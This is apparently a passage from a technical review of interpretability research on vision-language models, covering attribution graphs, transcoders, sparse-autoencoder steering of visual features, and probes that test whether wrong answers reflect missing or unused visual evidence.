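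Labeling is also harder than for text, because a visual token has no word to read. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate which parts of the image each visual token draws on inside the encoder. For each of the last K encoder layers, they average the attention matrices of the most focused heads, add the identity matrix (because each token also keeps its own content) and rescale the rows to sum to 1. Multiplying the resulting matrices gives the attention rollout:

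R = Ã₁ Ã₂ … Ã_K

A row of R, displayed over the photo, is a rough map of where that token's content came from.

If the features "stripes" and "fence" are both active at one visual token, they get the same map, so each feature's label still depends on what its highest-activating photos have in common. The map also leaves out the information that visual tokens exchange inside the language model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misses the relevant region.

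To make features easier to label, the researchers expanded their general collection of 28,000 photos with 20 to 100 photos related to the image they were tracing. For a photo of a sea otter, adding 30 more sea otter photos made the features much clearer. The added photos may also have biased the labels. A feature for wet fur could look like a sea otter feature if most of the wet fur in the collection belongs to sea otters.

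### What the graphs of Gemma 3 contain

The strongest result comes from a photo of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". In the graph, general visual features, including one for planets, lead to more specific ones and then to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and pictures of the planet. This feature contributes most to the answer. Yang and colleagues then suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated the Earth features from the graph for a photo of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth.

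Copying all the visual tokens from the Earth photo would probably have changed the answer too, but the swap shows that a selected set of labeled features is enough. The test covers only one pair of planets, though, and changing the start of the path and checking the answer doesn't verify each edge in between.

The Mars photo also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it contained neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a purely visual association. The graph can't establish that, because it shows which features are connected, not how the model learned the connection. Gemma's image encoder, SigLIP, learned from images paired with texts, and texts about Mars often mention spacecraft, so the association could have come from the texts.

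The sea otter photo activated a similar mixture of features. One also responded to sea lions, which look similar to sea otters. Another responded to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look nothing like otters but share the word "sea". A third related to the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. So some features that respond to pictures already reflect names and facts.

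In their graphs, Yang and colleagues found features that combine visual and semantic content only from about layer 20 of 34, though they don't give counts per layer. Wybitul and colleagues found a match between words and images at layer 1 of the same model. The two findings could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because a dictionary can hold separate entries for two similar directions, as in CLIP.

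Early features are also harder to recognize. Yang and colleagues say they have no mature method for interpreting low-level features, so they may have missed joint features in the early layers. They did find signs of pictures and meanings converging in lower layers in an arithmetic example. Layer 20 may therefore be where people can recognize joint features for objects, and the alignment may begin much earlier.

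The arithmetic example used a picture of an unfinished addition, 1 + 2. Lower layers had features for numerals, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. Other features responded to groups of three objects, or to the area around 3 on a chart's axis. Because visual features for "3" appeared in intermediate layers, Yang and colleagues suggest that the model calculates partly visually. But their appendix describes a group of semantic features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers that may do the addition instead. They also say they couldn't distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. A more informative test would be to force the visual "3" feature to a different number and check whether the answer changes to match.

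In the last case, Gemma 3 is shown a hand with six fingers and wrongly answers that there are five. The graph has a short path from the image, through a visual feature for a hand together with the number five, to the answer "5". The graph has no feature for six, and the score for "6" is no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The model seems to associate hands with five instead of counting the fingers.

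It's less clear why the sixth finger has no effect. Yang and colleagues write in the main text that hand features overshadow the model's visual counting, but in the appendix they lean towards the explanation that the encoder fails to represent six fingers. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right because it includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues point out the same limitation for language models, where the key step can be that some features suppress another. The dictionary might also lack a feature for six, with the information contained in the error nodes instead. Comparing the photo with one of an ordinary hand, and training a probe to count fingers from the visual tokens, would help distinguish these possibilities.

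### Testing the graphs

An attribution graph describes the rebuilt model, which may reach the same output as the original by different means. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those in the rebuilt one. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but differed considerably more over further layers. A path from an image patch to a word can cross dozens of layers, so long paths deserve less confidence than single edges.

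Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of MLPs and judged the results by inspection. The Mars swap therefore shows that the features have the expected effect in this substitute model, and an obvious next step would be to repeat it in the original Gemma 3. The researchers also grouped the features into circuits by hand and added up the edges between groups. Because this grouping requires judgment, especially when many near-duplicate visual features are active at once, another researcher might draw a different circuit from the same graph.

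A second study trained its own transcoders on the same VLM, so it doesn't show whether the results extend to other models. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compared transcoders with SAEs as a way to find the image patches that matter for a word in a caption. For each patch, they added up the contributions of all features:

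patch score = Σ activation × (decoder direction · gradient)

The gradient measures how the word's score responds to a small change in the MLP's output. The researchers then removed the ten image patches with the highest scores. In their published examples, removing the patches chosen by transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen by SAEs.

The comparison is puzzling because both networks were trained to rebuild the same MLP outputs and did so about equally well, leaving 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained. The sum of all of a network's features is its approximation of the MLP output, apart from a constant. So if the score is a plain sum, the two methods should rank patches almost identically. Any difference would come from the constants and the reconstruction errors, not from transcoders having found better features.

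Damianos and colleagues also paired photos with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect. That would be true of any patches if the answer doesn't depend on the photo, so this result says little about the method. It is more informative that the graphs for these questions had hardly any connections between the image and the answer. (The researchers also used properties of the graphs to predict hallucinations, with modest success.)

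Frozen attention leaves more of the computation unexplained for VLMs than for many text tasks, because information from the image can reach the answer only through attention. In the three-node example, the graph includes the 40% of attention that the last position gives the zebra's flank, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to the zebra instead of the fence, which is a large part of the computation if the question is about the animal.

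Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offer a way to fill this gap for language models. Before attention weights are scaled to sum to 1, the score between two positions depends on the product of their vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activations and directions of the features at the attending position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those at the position it attends to, and W is a matrix of the attention head. Errors and offsets add further terms. In one example, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a text about Aunt Sally in which the word "Aunt" came up again. The model attended to "Sally" partly because features for the names of aunts and uncles were active there. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the attention calculation,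 the model predicted other typical aunt names.

In a VLM, the same calculation could show whether an "animal" feature in the question attracts attention to "zebra" features in the image. However, to track which attention heads matter, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

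### Separate circuits for images and text

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs handle a picture and a description of it in the same way, as joint features in the later layers might suggest. The study used five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In the counting task, the model sees either a picture of several objects or a list such as "book tree book cup" and has to say how many there are of one kind. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of colored objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

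Their circuits consist of attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions, not SAE or transcoder features. They ranked these components by estimating how much the answer would change if each took its activation from a different prompt. A circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserves more than 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer when all other components take their activations from another prompt. These circuits contained 1–20% of all components for text and 3–20% for images.

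To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of shared components by the number in either circuit and corrected for chance:

normalized overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers then swapped parts of the circuits. In the text task, for instance, they kept the image circuit's components at the question's positions instead of the text circuit's.

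| Positions | Normalized overlap | Effect of exchanging components |
|---|---|---|
| Image, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0% | As bad as using random components |
| Question | 12% | Little effect |
| Last position | 38% | Little effect |

The image and its text equivalent therefore need different processing, while the components that handle the question and produce the answer are largely interchangeable. This makes the low overlap at the question's positions less striking. If several components do the same job, the ranking may select different ones for images and text even though either set would work for both.

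A difference in circuit size also limits how high the measure can go. In Qwen2-VL's color-ordering task, the text circuit has 2% of the components and the image circuit has 8%. Even if the image circuit contained the whole text circuit, the uncorrected overlap would be only 25%. Much of the size difference probably comes from images having more tokens, so the difference may matter less at the question's positions.

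Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens become more similar to the equivalent text in later layers, after much of their information has moved to other positions. To compensate, they copied the visual tokens from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions. On ordinary questions about photos, the gains were 3.2 to 4.6 points.

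The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which inflates these gains. As a control, they did the same with the text versions. The gains were smaller with text in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Recall of facts improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. If models miss these facts because recognition happens late, one might have expected a larger improvement, since the early layers process the visual tokens a second time.

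These results are compatible with the joint features that Yang and colleagues found, because different neurons can add the same direction to the residual stream. A "Mars" feature could be active for both the picture and the word even if different components produce it in each case. Neither study compared attribution graphs for the image and text versions of the same task. That comparison would show how many features the two computations share and at what depth they begin to share them.

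### Features that span several layers

Yang and colleagues suspect that many of the near-duplicates in their graphs come from training a separate transcoder for each layer. If a "zebra" direction persists through ten layers, each transcoder has to learn its own feature for it. A cross-layer transcoder, the type that Ameisen and colleagues mainly use, avoids this by letting a feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer l is:

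ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ

Here zₖ contains the feature activations at layer k, and the matrix Dₖ→ₗ converts them into a contribution to layer l.

In an 18-layer language model, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The replacement score, the share of influence that travels from input to output without passing through error nodes, rose from 0.37 to 0.61. Yang and colleagues don't report this score for their graphs of Gemma 3, so it's unclear how much of the computation passes through error nodes.

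Shorter paths can also be misleading. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph omits part of the computation.

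The computing resources needed to train cross-layer transcoders have been a major obstacle. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library for training these transcoders and building graphs from them. They trained one with 65,536 features per layer for the 16-layer language model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and report replacement scores of about 0.8. For Gemma 3's 34 layers, a cross-layer transcoder would need 595 decoder matrices instead of 34. At the width that Yang and colleagues used, these would contain about 250 billion numbers, roughly 60 times as many as the model. A VLM version would need to be much narrower or use a design that needs fewer resources. CLT-Forge also keeps attention frozen, so it wouldn't explain why a word attends to a particular patch.

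The benefit for images may be smaller than for text. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained both types on CLIP's image encoder and used them to replace its MLPs. Replacing the MLPs in every layer and at every position lowered CLIP's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 80.4% to 70.1% with separate transcoders and to 68.9% with the cross-layer type. Replacing them only for the summary vector did not lower accuracy with either type.

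Features from many earlier layers contributed to the cross-layer transcoder's prediction of the MLP output for the summary vector, but for image patches most of the contribution came from features in the same layer. That leaves less for cross-layer features to merge in image patches. Visual tokens inside a language model may behave differently, as the near-duplicates in Gemma 3 suggest.

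## Does changing a visual feature change the answer?

When researchers replaced the Mars features in Gemma 3 with Earth features, the answer changed to Earth. Steering experiments like this one are more informative than labels or heat maps, because they test whether a feature has any effect. But they only prove that a feature can affect the answer, not that the model normally uses it.

For example, suppose a model recognizes zebras by how far a visual token extends along a direction u. Zebra photos typically reach 4 units. An SAE feature v has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to u, and the rest of v has no effect on the answer. At its usual activation of 2, the feature adds only 0.4 units along u, which rarely changes the answer. If a researcher sets the activation to 20, the feature adds 4 units and the model answers "zebra". Steering with v works even though the model normally uses v very little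 to recognize zebras.

Removing a feature when the model processes images that naturally activate it gives better evidence than steering of how the model normally uses that feature. The ablations of spatial features in PaliGemma 2 are an example. Most steering studies push visual features to strengths that may never occur in ordinary images.

### Editing features in the image encoder

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the study that introduced the monosemanticity score, also steered LLaVA-1.5-7B through its image encoder. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP, where LLaVA takes its input. To steer, they set one feature to a chosen value α at every patch, left the other activations alone and decoded the result:

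âₖ = α, and âⱼ = aⱼ for every other feature j

The decoded vectors then went through the projector as usual, so the language model itself stayed the same.

In one example, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. Increasing a feature for pencils first gave the poem attributes of pencils and eventually made it mention only pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. In a photo of a cutting board, lowering a "knife" feature made LLaVA first misidentify the knives as wooden utensils and then leave them out, while it still described the board and the strawberries.

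For a larger test, the researchers set α to 100 and asked LLaVA to say in one word what an image showed. They used CLIP to measure the similarity between this word and the 16 images that most strongly activate the steered feature. For comparison, correct pairs of ImageNet photos and class names score 0.283 on average, and random pairs score 0.185. Steering 1,000 features, one at a time, on the white image raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259. Steering ten features on 1,000 ImageNet photos raised it from 0.211 to 0.263. Both averages rose from just over a quarter of the way between the random and correct scores to more than three-quarters.

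The edits usually change the answer in the expected direction, but the test covered only the first 1,000 of about 65,000 features. A Matryoshka SAE tends to put broad, common features first, and the rarer ones may be harder to steer. Because the edits apply to every patch, they also can't show whether a feature affects how the model processes one particular object.

### Replacing one object and keeping the scene

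Kravets and colleagues tested this with VISTA, their method of training the projector so that visual tokens fit a text SAE. They edited visual tokens inside the language model, and only at the patches that show the object. To remove a cat, they subtracted the direction of a "cat" text feature from those tokens, and to replace it with a dog, they added the direction of a "dog" feature:

removal: v ← v − βd_cat

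replacement: v ← v + αd_dog

Both α and β were 10. The edits applied to the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of LLaMA.

The test used 100 COCO photos in which the object filled 2–30% of the image, and a language model scored each new description from 0 to 2. An edit scored 0 if the description still named the original object or, for a replacement, left out the new one. A successful edit scored 2 if the rest of the description stayed true to the photo, and 1 if the description added invented details.

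Kravets and colleagues compared VISTA with two methods that edit CLIP's features before the projector: a version of PatchSAE that they adapted for steering, and the method by Pach and colleagues. The table lists how many of the 100 descriptions scored 2, 1 and 0, followed by the mean score. The VLMs with and without VISTA all use Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Patches edited | Removal: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean | Replacement: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean |
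|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues, CLIP | All | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| Pach and colleagues, CLIP | Object | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
| PatchSAE, CLIP | Object | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |
| VISTA, DINOv2 | Object | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
| VISTA, I-JEPA | Object | 8 / 25 / 67 | 0.41 | 17 / 47 / 36 | 0.81 |
| VISTA, CLIP | Object | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
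| No SAE constraint, DINOv2 | Object | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| No SAE constraint, CLIP | Object | 13 / 20 / 67 | 0.46 | 16 / 6 / 78 | 0.38 |

VISTA with DINOv2 had the best mean for both tasks, and it did about as well with Gemma-2-9B (1.46 and 1.49) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (1.29 and 1.56). For removal, the object disappeared in 96 cases with VISTA and in 95 with the best encoder-based method, by Pach and colleagues. VISTA scored higher mainly because the rest of its description was more accurate, while the method by Pach and colleagues usually added false details.

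Replacing an object is better evidence than removing it that the text features keep their meaning at visual tokens. Almost any disruption of an object's patches could make the model stop mentioning the object, and the study didn't test random directions as a control. But a random disruption is very unlikely to make the model name the chosen new object.

The researchers also checked whether the edit just makes the model more likely to write "dog", using a photo of a cat on a couch. When they edited the visual tokens, the model described a dog sitting on a couch with a pillow. When they applied the same edit to the text tokens, with the photo still present, it described a dog playing in the grass next to a cat. This supports the idea that editing the visual tokens changes how the model processes the image, but the test used only one photo.

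The comparison with encoder-based steering is less clear because those methods used CLIP, while VISTA's best results used DINOv2. When both used CLIP and edited only the object's patches, the encoder-based methods did better (0.65–0.71 against 0.40 for removal, and 0.60–0.99 against 0.18 for replacement). Editing DINOv2's own features with an SAE would show how much of VISTA's advantage comes from the encoder.

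The low scores without the constraint, 0.22 and 0.06 for DINOv2, suggest that text directions have little effect on ordinary visual tokens. That agrees with the earlier failure to steer LLaVA-NeXT with vectors from class names. But the constraint probably shortens visual tokens, so the same edit would have a larger effect on them. This may explain part of the difference. Scaling each edit to the length of the token would separate the two explanations.

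### Why the model invents substitutes

After Kravets and colleagues removed the cat from the couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. After they removed a bird from a branch, it described a fish hanging from the branch. With DINOv2, 49 removals led to invented details, while 28 replacements did.

Their explanation is that subtracting a direction doesn't fill in the background behind the object. The altered tokens still take up the same part of the image, and their other features may still indicate an animal or something sitting on a couch, so the model describes something that fits. A replacement gives the model a specific object to describe.

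The size of the edit may contribute. Setting a feature to zero would subtract its activation at each patch, but this method always subtracts 10. If the "cat" activation at a patch is 3, the edit leaves −7 along that direction, which the SAE can't represent because its activations are never negative. The model may not be able to process such a token sensibly.

With CLIP, the edits often had no effect, and in some published examples the description stayed the same word for word. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to poor localization, since the strongest object features in this model usually peak outside the object. Editing all the patches ruined the description instead. When they tried to turn the cat into a dog this way, the model described a person in a blue jacket standing by a fence.

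Poor localization can't be the only reason for CLIP's low steering scores. With Gemma-2-9B, most of CLIP's object features peaked inside the object, but the scores were only 0.36 for removal and 0.62 for replacement. Any object information that CLIP has spread to other patches would survive a local edit, just as object information survived when researchers removed an object's tokens from LLaVA-1.5. The edit may also be too small relative to CLIP's token vectors, if they are longer than DINOv2's.

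### Editing two sets of features at once

Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, concludes that features are not independent parts whose effects add up when several are edited at once. Zhou trained an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on simple drawings of colored shapes, with seven kinds of question, such as counting and spatial relations.

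One set of features, called Pattern, distinguished a particular task from the other tasks. A second set, called Global, distinguished complex reasoning from plain captioning. Zhou multiplied the features in a set S by a factor λ at all the visual tokens:

h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1)zⱼfⱼ, summed over the features j in S

Here h is the original token, zⱼ is the activation of feature j and fⱼ is its direction. On the test questions, editing the Pattern set with λ = 2 raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. Editing both sets together with λ = 0.5 lowered it by 1.71 points. Editing the same feature sets had larger effects on NLVR2, a benchmark of natural photos. Accuracy there rose by 2.54 points with the Pattern set and fell by 6.29 points with both sets.

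Zhou chose the two factors so that the edits would change the tokens by about the same amount, and interprets the drop in accuracy as interference between the sets. But according to the formula, λ = 2 doubles the features and λ = 0.5 halves them, so the experiment compares strengthening one set with weakening two. If the features help the model answer, weakening them should lower accuracy even when the sets are independent.

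The drop on the synthetic questions is also small. The combined edit lowered accuracy by 1.67 points in samples of 600 questions, but by only 0.62 in samples of 1,000. Control edits with shuffled feature sets lowered it by about 0.7 points.

Zhou argues that the two sets interfere because their average directions partly oppose each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.33, and so cancel out. But two vectors of length 1 with this similarity have a sum of length 1.16, compared with 1.41 if they were at right angles, so most of the combined edit survives. Zhou also reports that 45% of feature pairs across the two sets have a negative similarity, but random directions would give about 50%.

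To measure interference, one would edit each set alone and both together, always with the same factor:

interaction = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

An interaction of zero would mean that the effects are additive. Zhou's main results don't include the Global set alone or both sets with λ = 2, so the interaction is unknown.

Features can still interact, which is a good reason not to treat them as independent. If two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.33, strengthening the first by 3 units also moves the token's vector back by about 1 unit along the second. Later layers then rescale the vector and apply nonlinear functions, so even features at right angles can change each other's effect on the answer. These interactions aren't necessarily harmful, since steering whole groups of related features worked well in the SAE++ experiments.

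### Steering a model to decline

A practical test of features is whether editing them improves answers more than simpler methods do. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (*Dr. No*, 2026) tried to make LLaVA-1.6 decline questions that can't be answered from the image. They used existing SAEs for the language model and looked for features at the last position of the prompt.

To find the features, they wrote multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. Some were answerable, and others asked about absent objects, made false assumptions, came with the wrong image or lacked the correct option. They kept only the questions that LLaVA handled correctly and selected the three features that were most active when it declined and the three that were most active when it answered. The steering vector is the sum of the first three directions minus the sum of the other three:

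h ← h + αg(v_decline − v_answer)

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the features for declining to answer are already active. This limits the effect on questions that LLaVA can answer.

The table shows results on two benchmarks. For UNK-VQA, the harmonic mean is high only if accuracy is high on both answerable and unanswerable questions. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. Its score is the percentage of pairs where the model gets both right, averaged over three types of unsolvable question.

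| Method | UNK-VQA: answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| Instruction to decline if necessary | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 46.8 |
| Rejecting answers with low probability | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Asking the model if its answer is correct | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Steering without an SAE | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
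| Random SAE features | – | – | 35.6 | 38.1 |
| Selected SAE features | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Selected SAE features and instruction | 4.0 | 95.8 | 7.6 | 49.2 |

Random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features matters. But the advantage over simple methods is small. On UNK-VQA, steering without an SAE scored 38.2, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the SAE features (38.0–39.5). Adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option reached 38.0 at its best setting. On MM-UPD, the instruction alone beat the SAE features alone, and rejecting answers with low probability scored higher than both. Combining the features with the instruction gave the highest score, but its confidence interval overlaps widely with that of the probability method.

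The features worked best when the question didn't match the image, and the share of correct pairs rose from 53.4% to 57.6%. When the only problem was a missing correct option, the share rose from 24.6% to 30.2%, far below the 41.3% achieved by rejecting low-probability answers. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single direction controls declining to answer for every type of unanswerable question.

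Their ablations also provide the comparison missing from Zhou's study. On UNK-VQA, adding only the directions for declining raised the harmonic mean by 3.0 points, subtracting only the directions for answering raised it by 1.1, and doing both raised it by 3.5. On MM-UPD, the gains were 3.8, 1.3 and 6.0 points. The combined gain is slightly below the sum of the separate gains on UNK-VQA and slightly above it on MM-UPD, but both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. These two sets of features, at least, can be combined without harm.

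The steering vector was the same for text and visual tokens, so these results don't show whether changing the visual tokens contributed anything. The selected features may represent a general tendency to decline rather than something LLaVA detects in the image.

### Choosing features to fit the question

*NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes only visual tokens. The researchers trained an SAE on the visual tokens at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used a language model to label its features, and sorted the features into 64 groups with similar labels. For each question, a small trained network picks five groups, and the system finds the patches where they are most active. Another trained module then adds information from the selected features back into those patches' tokens. At layer 20, a final step weakens the two directions in which the visual tokens vary most, so that they don't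 obscure weaker details.

On CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.6%. Most of the gain came from questions about distance. NeuronEye adds 107 million trained parameters, so the comparisons with other versions of the system matter more than the total gain.

| Version | CV-Bench overall (%) | Distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.5 | 76.2 |
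| Extra modules trained without sparse features | 76.5 | 69.8 |
| Features in random groups | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary vectors instead of features, with the final step | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| Features in labeled groups | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Full NeuronEye | 81.6 | 85.7 |

Random groups brought almost no improvement, so the labels capture something useful about which features belong together. The version with ordinary vectors gained 0.9 of the 3.1 points, and the SAE features added the other 2.2. This is a clearer advantage over a method without an SAE than abstention steering had. The result doesn't show that Qwen normally uses these groups, because the added modules learned how to turn them into helpful changes.

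NeuronEye also raised accuracy on the BLINK benchmark's questions about multiple views of a scene, from 55.6% to 63.9%. Nearly all the other methods Yan and colleagues tested scored exactly 55.6%, which could happen if the model kept choosing the same option. If so, some of the gain may come from getting the model to vary its answers.

The benefit doesn't extend to every model and task. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, accuracy rose by 12.1 points for spatial relations but fell by 8.3 for counting. On medical images, Qwen's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%, with the largest loss, 5.5 points, on questions about biological attributes. Yan and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on everyday photos lacks features for specialized medical content. If so, rebuilding the visual tokens from the features it has could add misleading information about a scan, even when the original model handled that scan better.

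## Do wrong answers come from missing visual features or unused ones?

Suppose a VLM receives a photo of a white fence and answers that the fence is brown. The encoder may have failed to represent the color, or the visual tokens may have represented "white" and the model answered "brown" anyway because fences in text are often brown. A better encoder would help only if the color is missing from the tokens. Otherwise, the language model has to learn to use it.

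### Where an answer can go wrong

The table lists four possible failures in the fence example and the measurements that would identify each.

| Failure | Expected measurements |
|---|---|
| The encoder never represents the color | Probes for "white" fail on the encoder's output for this photo but work on other photos |
| The projector loses it | Probes succeed on the encoder's output but fail on the first visual tokens |
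| The language model doesn't use it | Probes succeed on the visual tokens, and an intervention that adds no information about the color corrects the answer |
| Language expectations override it | Probes succeed on the visual tokens, and the model gives the same wrong answer when the image is blank |

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, placed probes at three of these points: after the encoder, after the projector and at the language model's output. Real cases can be harder to sort than the table suggests. A projector usually maps each vector to one with more dimensions, so it rarely deletes information, but it can shrink a direction until later layers hardly respond to it, even though a probe might still read it. The encoder can also represent something false, such as "brown" for a white fence in shadow.

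A weak encoder doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted attention in three VLMs built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's output already contains semantic information that the language model can read, and that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in that output.

Attribution graphs alone often can't separate these failures, as the case of the six-fingered hand showed.

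### Evidence for the right answer behind wrong ones

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a VLM answers wrongly even though its visual tokens contain the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photos. Each prompt listed the 11 colors, 15 materials or 5 shapes the model could choose from.

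Their probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens's ranking of the vocabulary at each visual token. If the fence is white, the token's score is the share of words for other colors that rank below "white":

score = number of competing words ranked below the right word / number of competing words

For each layer, VELens averages this score over the tokens inside the object's annotated box. A small classifier then uses the scores from all layers to predict whether the tokens contain evidence for "white". The classifier was trained on objects whose attributes people had labeled as present or absent.

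The model must also find the right object. The best test for this checked whether attention from the object's name in the question was denser inside the object's box than outside it. Veikherman and colleagues count an error as a case of unused evidence only if both the attribute and the object pass their tests.

The table shows how well the probes worked and what they found. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

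| Measure | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for color | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AUC for material | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AUC for shape | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AUC for attribute and object together | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Errors with evidence for the right answer | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Lower bound on this share | 77.5% | 61.0% |

The lower bound allows for a probe that sometimes detects evidence that isn't there. To calculate it, the researchers added noise to the object, which weakens the evidence, and ran the probe again:

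lower bound = 1 − (share of errors without detected evidence / the same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. The published bound implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise. If the probe also finds nothing in at least 69% of the errors where evidence is truly missing, then evidence is missing in at most 0.156 / 0.69, or about 23%, of all errors and present in at least 77%.

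To get a similar upper bound, the researchers blurred everything except the object. This raised detection by only about two percentage points, so the bound is close to 100% and not very informative.

The lower bound assumes that noisy images resemble real cases of missing evidence. They may not, because noise also removes cues that correlate with the right answer. If the encoder misses the color of a wooden table but represents the wood, the probe might infer "brown" from the material. The probe would then detect evidence more often in such cases than in noisy images, and the true share of unused evidence could be below the bound.

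The right answer can also score high when a wrong answer has more support. If "brown" ranks first at the fence and "white" ranks second among the 11 colors, "white" still outranks nine of the other ten and scores about 0.9. The probe may well count this as evidence for "white", although a model that answered "brown" would be following its visual tokens. Running the probe on the model's wrong answers too would show how common this is.

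The 84.4% and 70.0% figures therefore probably include some ambiguous representations. They also apply only to simple attributes of a single object. Models can fail on questions about relations, counting or outside knowledge in ways this method doesn't measure.

### When the encoder beats the whole model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own encoders on tasks that depend on visual detail. In each VLM, the encoder and language model had stayed frozen while the projector was trained, so the VLM contained exactly the encoder that was tested separately.

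In one task, the first image has a marked point, and the model must choose which of four points in a second image matches it. To test the encoder, the researchers compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four options and chose the most similar. They tested the VLM with an ordinary multiple-choice question, once with the images and once with a blank input.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the four encoders. Chance is 25% for the matching tasks and 50% for depth and art style.

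| Task | DINOv2: encoder | VLM | VLM, blank | CLIP: encoder | VLM | VLM, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
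| Matching art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most tasks, the VLMs did little better with the images than without them. They also favored the same answer letters in both conditions, which Fu and colleagues interpret as a bias inherited from the language model. A similar preference for certain letters is weaker evidence than matching answers on individual questions, because a model can choose "A" equally often in both conditions but for different questions.

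The projector doesn't seem to be at fault. The same comparisons between vectors still worked after the projector and through most of the language model. For DINOv2, accuracy on two tasks dropped sharply at the last layer, but this can't explain the errors, because no later layer uses the visual tokens.

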